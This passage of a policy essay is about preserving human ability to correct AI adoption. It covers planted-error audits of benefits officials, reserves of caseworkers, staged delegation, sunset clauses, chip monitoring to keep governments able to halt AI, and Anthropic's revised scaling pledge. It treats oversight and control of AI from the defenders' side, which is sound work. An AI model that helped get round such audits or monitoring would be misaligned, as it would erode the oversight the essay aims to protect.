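| Share of state revenue from work | Citizens lose leverage over the state | Fairly early | Tax data exist, but don't separate out AI |
| Labour's share of income | People lose economic influence | Late | No agreed threshold |
| Variance and autocorrelation | A tipping point is near | Late or never | Too little data |

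The first three indicators could already have prompted action, though none of them justified broad limits on AI. The rise in AI-led research was a good reason for governments to demand independent checks of the companies' figures and to expect less time for legislation. If Anthropic had been measuring the trend in its conversations in mid-2025, it could have started testing new models then for their effects on users over longer periods. The gap in young people's employment was a reason to support traineeships in jobs whose skills a country needs to keep. All of these responses would have been useful even if AI turned out not to be the cause.

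Labour's share of income would probably give a clear signal only after many firms had replaced their staff. If the decline took decades, the signal could still be useful, since a society might have time to retrain people. If it took ten years, the signal would come too late to give the ministry the ten years' notice it needed for its caseworkers. Living standards would fall later still, and if the loss were only relative, they might not fall at all.

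The best candidate indicators for protecting reversibility are ones for which no general figures exist. A government could find out within a year how many of its officials can detect a planted error and how many could teach someone else to do the job without AI. It can't collect those figures retrospectively, so if no agency runs these tests in 2026, nobody in 2036 will be able to tell whether a poor result is a recent decline or how things always were.

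## Measures that keep later correction possible

An indicator can reveal that officials are losing the ability to overrule AI, but someone still has to preserve that ability. Because people predict the effects of new technologies badly, Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to make decisions whose mistakes could be corrected.

### Corrigible decisions

Croy quotes Collingridge's definition of a corrigible decision. People can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and at little expense. (AI researchers use "corrigible" for something else, an AI system that lets people change it or shut it down.)

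Suppose a council wants AI to allocate its flats. It could buy a system for the whole city and dismiss its housing officers, or it could rent the software for one district, keep the officers, and compare the results with those of a similar district. If the software ranked disabled applicants too low, the council would find the mistake sooner under the second plan, fewer families would be affected, and the officers would still be there to reassess them.

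Collingridge took this approach from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can expose errors in a theory but never prove it true. Collingridge thought that people can likewise find errors in a decision about new technology but never prove it right. Nobody knows all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities, so he would have rejected any calculation that started from an estimated probability of harm, such as 30 percent.

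According to Genus and Stirling, writers on responsible innovation often reduce Collingridge's advice to watching for errors and fixing them, though he considered other strategies equivalent. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer small units to large ones, and choose technologies that still work tolerably well after a mistake. When nobody knows what a reversal would cost, he recommended the option with low fixed costs. A ministry could follow this advice by renting different software for each region, which would be less efficient than a single system but would leave it with alternatives.

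Collingridge also drew on Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who favoured small policy changes that the affected groups continually negotiate. He wrote that learning by trial and error requires groups that share power, each with a veto, and he wanted public scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched. Genus and Stirling find that later work pays more attention to researchers, funders and companies than to citizens. This imbalance matters for gradual disempowerment because a ministry could make every decision reversible but reverse only those that inconvenienced the ministry.

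Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would get real influence. They find his preference for small steps hard to reconcile with problems that need large changes soon, such as climate change.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. A carmaker in 1908, for example, couldn't have budgeted for monitoring pollution that nobody could foresee or measure. Croy also finds the advice to keep options open too vague, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and only the desirable ones are worth protecting. Identifying those takes some ability to predict, which Collingridge denied that people have. And if mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the precautions waste money that could have gone to an urgent goal.

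These objections defeat the claim that every technology should be corrigible. Croy concludes, more moderately, that developers should include some corrigible options among the alternatives they pursue. This is feasible for gradual disempowerment because it requires only modest prediction. A ministry can know that skills take longer to replace than software without foreseeing how AI will change society. It can also work out what keeping caseworkers would cost, though it can't know how many it will need.

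### A reserve of skilled people

The most direct measure is to keep some people doing the work without AI. Suppose an agency used to employ 400 caseworkers to decide 400,000 benefit claims a year. It now uses software but keeps 20 caseworkers, who decide 5 percent of the claims from beginning to end. At $80,000 each, they cost $1.6 million a year, compared with $32 million for the original staff.

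Twenty caseworkers couldn't take over if the software failed tomorrow, but they could train others. If each trained four newcomers a year, and the newcomers could train others after their first year, the agency would have 100 caseworkers after one year and 500 after two. Keeping caseworkers in reserve also provides evidence, since the agency can compare their decisions with the software's on similar claims.

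This measure can fail even if the reserve still exists on paper. If managers send it only the simplest claims, its members forget how to handle the difficult ones, so the agency should assign claims at random. The old procedure may also stop working as conditions change. For example, once claimants use AI to write fifty-page applications, a caseworker may no longer get through 1,000 a year.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes requiring human deliberation for certain high-impact decisions. Sahoo accepts that AI might make these decisions better or faster, but wants people to make them anyway because their ability to deliberate declines when they don't use it. Much of the harm from slower or worse decisions would fall on the people waiting for them, so the requirement is easier to defend for setting the rules of a benefit than for deciding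 a particular family's claim when this month's rent depends on it.

### Delegating in stages

An agency can also limit how much it delegates before it knows the results. It might let the software only recommend decisions for a year, then let it approve simple claims on its own, and only later let it refuse any. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 2 percent of the claims it decides and nobody notices for six months. If it decides every claim, 4,000 people lose money they were entitled to, compared with 200 if it decides 5 percent of them.

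Each stage needs exit terms, which state how the agency can go back. The contract could let the agency cancel at short notice, export its records in a format other systems can read, and keep the supplier's help for a year while it changes over. The supplier will charge more for these rights, and the agency will wait longer for its savings.

Introducing software in stages is a good way to catch errors that appear quickly. It is less good at catching loss of skill, because officials who used the old procedure for twenty years will still remember it when the first stage ends. The results may look excellent at every stage until those officials retire. Agencies also tend to build the savings from one stage into the next year's budget, so returning to the old procedure requires new money, while continuing saves more. An agency could counter this by testing whether it can still work without the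 software, for example by running one office without it for a week each year.

### Expiry dates and reviews

A review clause requires someone to examine a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force whatever they find. A sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless parliament renews it. It matters which rule expires, because a limit on AI with a sunset clause lapses if parliament is too busy or divided to renew it. If an agency's permission to delegate to AI expires every five years instead, the agency has to justify the delegation again each time.

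The second kind gives critics a regular opportunity that doesn't depend on a crisis. It also takes up parliamentary time and makes suppliers reluctant to invest in a system they might have to withdraw.

Renewing an expiring law can easily become routine. In 2001 the US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Expiring permissions to use AI have a further weakness, because a benefits agency may have no caseworkers left when the date arrives. Parliament must then either renew the permission or leave claimants without money. A sunset clause gives parliament a real choice only if the agency has also paid for a fallback.

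### Protected budgets

A reserve of caseworkers is an obvious target for cuts because it seems to achieve nothing in a normal year. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that prevent long-term harm, which only a supermajority could change. If a flood then left thousands of people homeless, ministers could not cancel the caseworkers' training to pay for the emergency.

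He admits that this is wasteful, since the protected institutions would keep their money while a crisis went underfunded. His simulation suggests that the waste is worthwhile. In it, institutions reach the point of no return after about 18 years with no reforms, about 25 with public registers of objections and minimum attention for important problems, and about 38 with protected budgets. But the text of the same paper gives 25 to 35 years for the registers and minimum attention, and the model's equation leaves out hiring and training, which a protected budget would pay for. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the reform would work.

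Protecting an agency's budget may not preserve its trained staff. The agency could spend the money on consultants who use AI, or inflation could leave it able to pay for only half as many people after ten years. A law that protected a number of trained staff, and made the agency prove their skills, would be harder to evade. Either law could also preserve a useless institution, because a minister would need a supermajority to end even a bad programme.

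Sahoo also proposes "firewalls" to stop power in one part of society from spreading to another. Governments would limit some flows of capital, restrict political speech by companies, and keep cultural institutions independent of political and economic pressure. The danger of power spreading this way is real, but most newspapers belong to companies, so a government could use a badly written restriction on corporate speech to silence its critics.

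### Keeping the ability to restrain AI

Barnett has five proposals for keeping governments able to slow or stop AI development:

- Governments should find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work.
- They should keep chip production in a few places by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment.
- They should fund research on monitoring that can distinguish training a model from using one, and that can withstand an attack by a hostile state.
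- They should require AI companies to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect employees who reveal dangers. They could also place permanent inspectors in the companies, as the United States does in nuclear power stations.
- The United States and China should exchange information about their large data centres and the abilities of their models.

These measures would make it possible, but not mandatory, to halt development. One of them has a drawback that matters for disempowerment. To keep chips where inspectors can monitor them, Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. Small companies would then depend on a few large ones for computing power. Barnett prefers this concentration because it makes monitoring easier, but it conflicts with Collingridge's preference for many small units, which are easier to change.

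*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly warns that international restraint in general could concentrate power, or give authoritarian states an advantage if democracies restrain themselves unwisely. The essay still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI.

Winter and Bullock recommend some of the same preparation, although they expect AI's benefits to outweigh its risks and oppose strict rules for now. They want governments to pay for expertise, test models before release, and create secure channels through which employees can report dangers. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. This agreement among people with such different expectations suggests that preparation is politically easier than restriction. However, these measures would not keep human caseworkers in benefits offices.

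### A trigger rule for a benefits agency

A trigger rule is a commitment made in advance to take a stated action when a stated measurement crosses a threshold. It lets a legislature settle an argument before the agency depends on the answer. In this invented example, software decides 60 percent of the agency's 400,000 claims alone and recommends a decision on the rest, which officials review. The law contains the following rule:

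| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | How many of 200 planted errors the officials catch each quarter |
| Threshold | Fewer than 140 |
| Who checks | The national audit office, using people who have decided claims themselves |
| Automatic action | Within 30 days, the share that software decides alone falls from 60 to 40 percent |
| Way back | The share can rise again after two consecutive results of at least 150 |
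| Who can suspend | Two thirds of a parliamentary committee, including an opposition member, for 90 days at most and once a year |

The auditors copy the planted errors from real past mistakes and spread them randomly across offices. They publish the result within two weeks. Neither the agency nor its software supplier takes part, since both would benefit from a good result.

The test is more reliable with more planted errors. With 200, officials who normally catch 80 percent would fall below the threshold of 140 by chance in fewer than one in a thousand quarterly tests. If their true rate had fallen to 60 percent, the test would almost certainly reveal it. With only 20 planted errors and a threshold of 14, about one quarterly test in twelve would give a false alarm, and the test would miss a fall to 60 percent one time in four.

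Suppose officials catch 158 errors in the first quarter, 151 in the second and 134 in the third. The rule then moves 80,000 claims a year from software to people, who regain practice by deciding them without seeing a recommendation. If each caseworker decides 1,000 claims a year, this takes 80 caseworkers. The agency must already employ them, perhaps on appeals, at a cost of $6.4 million a year, or $16 per claim. Otherwise the moved claims will just sit in a queue, and the committee will have a good reason to suspend the rule.

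Moving claims from software to caseworkers may also harm claimants. If the software makes mistakes in 1 percent of claims and caseworkers in 4 percent, moving 20,000 claims a quarter causes 600 additional mistakes. The agency could reduce this number by having the software check each decision after the caseworker makes it and a second caseworker review any disagreements.

Officials could pass the test by rejecting almost everything, so the auditors also have to count how many correct recommendations officials overrule. The rule is also narrow, because it protects officials' ability to supervise software but not claimants' influence over what the benefit pays or who qualifies.

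A minister who disliked the result could still ask parliament to repeal the rule. Two recent cases show what happened to AI commitments when they became inconvenient.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. The rules required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said this implied a temporary pause in training if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

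Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. The policy doesn't require a delay if a less careful competitor is close behind. Anthropic itself judges which situation applies.

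The company's main reason was competition. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. A single company might also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place, since the research organization RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

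Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also said the old version had some successes, including pushing its staff to develop better filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

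Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the policy change as a broken promise. It also reports that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless, because if Anthropic couldn't keep one, they see little reason to expect other companies to. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

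Holden Karnofsky defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself more firmly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

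Karnofsky is right that the pledge was never unconditional, but the critics' complaint doesn't depend on whether Anthropic broke its own rules. A pledge to pause is most valuable when the company has a lot to lose by pausing, and competition gives it a lot to lose. If the company can withdraw the pledge because of competition, outsiders can't rely on it when they need it most.

The pledge was weaker than the benefits rule in almost every part. Its measurement was ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. The company chose the threshold and mostly did the checking itself. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to represent its long-term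 mission, and does not need the agreement of a court or legislature.

Unlike Anthropic, a benefits agency has no competitor that will take its claimants if it slows down, so its trigger rule might survive pressure that a company's would not. The agency would instead face budget pressure, which can influence ministers just as strongly.

### The EU's postponed duties

The postponement of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems shows that a law can also give way.

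| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with its duties due to start in stages |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law, known as the Omnibus, enters into force |
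| 2 August 2026 | Original start for most high-risk systems, including those for jobs and benefits |
| 2 August 2027 | Original start for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for the first group |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for the second group |

The Omnibus took effect six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the product rules by 12. If the new dates hold, people applying for benefits will get these protections more than six and a half years after the first proposal.

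Supporters of the delay pointed out that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and that several governments had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company could have spent heavily on a system for human oversight and then found that the standard required a different one. Supporters also feared that unclear duties would put European companies at a disadvantage. On this view, the postponement was the kind of correction Collingridge wanted, because legislators noticed a problem and changed the timetable before the problem did much damage.

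Digital rights groups objected that people would remain unprotected while public bodies and employers kept installing the systems. The delay also favored companies that had expected it over those that had prepared on time. After one delay, a company may reasonably wait to see whether there will be another.

The objection is stronger because systems installed before the rules apply may become entrenched. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly, but it required public bodies to comply by August 2030. If the exemption moves with the new dates, private employers will have 16 more months to install hiring software that may never have to comply.

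The Commission first proposed something close to a trigger rule. The duties would have started once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the dates that now apply. Companies help write the standards, so those that wanted more time could have gained it by working slowly. With a fixed date, everyone can at least see when legislators postpone the duties.

### Rules that are easy to loosen

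Both cases illustrate the main objection to Collingridge's remedy. If a rule is easy to correct, powerful groups can also easily loosen it, and outsiders may be unable to tell which has happened. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The extension could have been a sensible correction, a convenient relaxation, or both.

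Easy revision can also strengthen a rule. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had gone through four more versions in less than five months. One of them let the company's trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which made the checking more independent.

Making every rule hard to change would not solve the problem either, because the groups with the most influence today would write the rules, and their mistakes and privileges would be difficult to remove. For example, a company could support a strict licensing law because it kept out competitors, then rely on a supermajority requirement to keep the law in place.

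One reply is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The benefits agency reduces delegation after a single bad test result but needs two good ones to increase it. This approach suits harms that are hard to undo. But if legislators applied it to every limit on AI, restrictions could accumulate long after people had learned that some were useless, and Thierer's complaint about lost benefits would be stronger.

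A more selective approach separates rules about AI from rules about who can check and change them. Parliament could let the agency adjust the 60 percent share every year as the software improved, but require a two-thirds vote to remove the independent audit, the publication of its results or the reserve of caseworkers. If the agency set the share too high, people would still have the evidence and the staff to lower it. Winter and Bullock propose legal definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature could, and this separation would make such flexibility safer.

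Collingridge would probably have suggested sharing the power to revise the rule. If claimants, caseworkers and the ministry each had a veto over loosening it, the ministry couldn't loosen it alone. Vetoes can also block improvements, so they are safest when limited to changes that remove someone's ability to object. Claimants would also have to choose their own representatives, because the ministry could otherwise appoint people who always agreed with it.

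All these protections depend on institutions that could themselves lose influence. A two-thirds vote offers little safety if most members of parliament rely on money from automated firms. An audit office that replaced its experienced caseworkers with the supplier's software could keep publishing quarterly results after losing the ability to recognize an error. The law would therefore also have to protect the auditors' skills and let someone outside the office test them.
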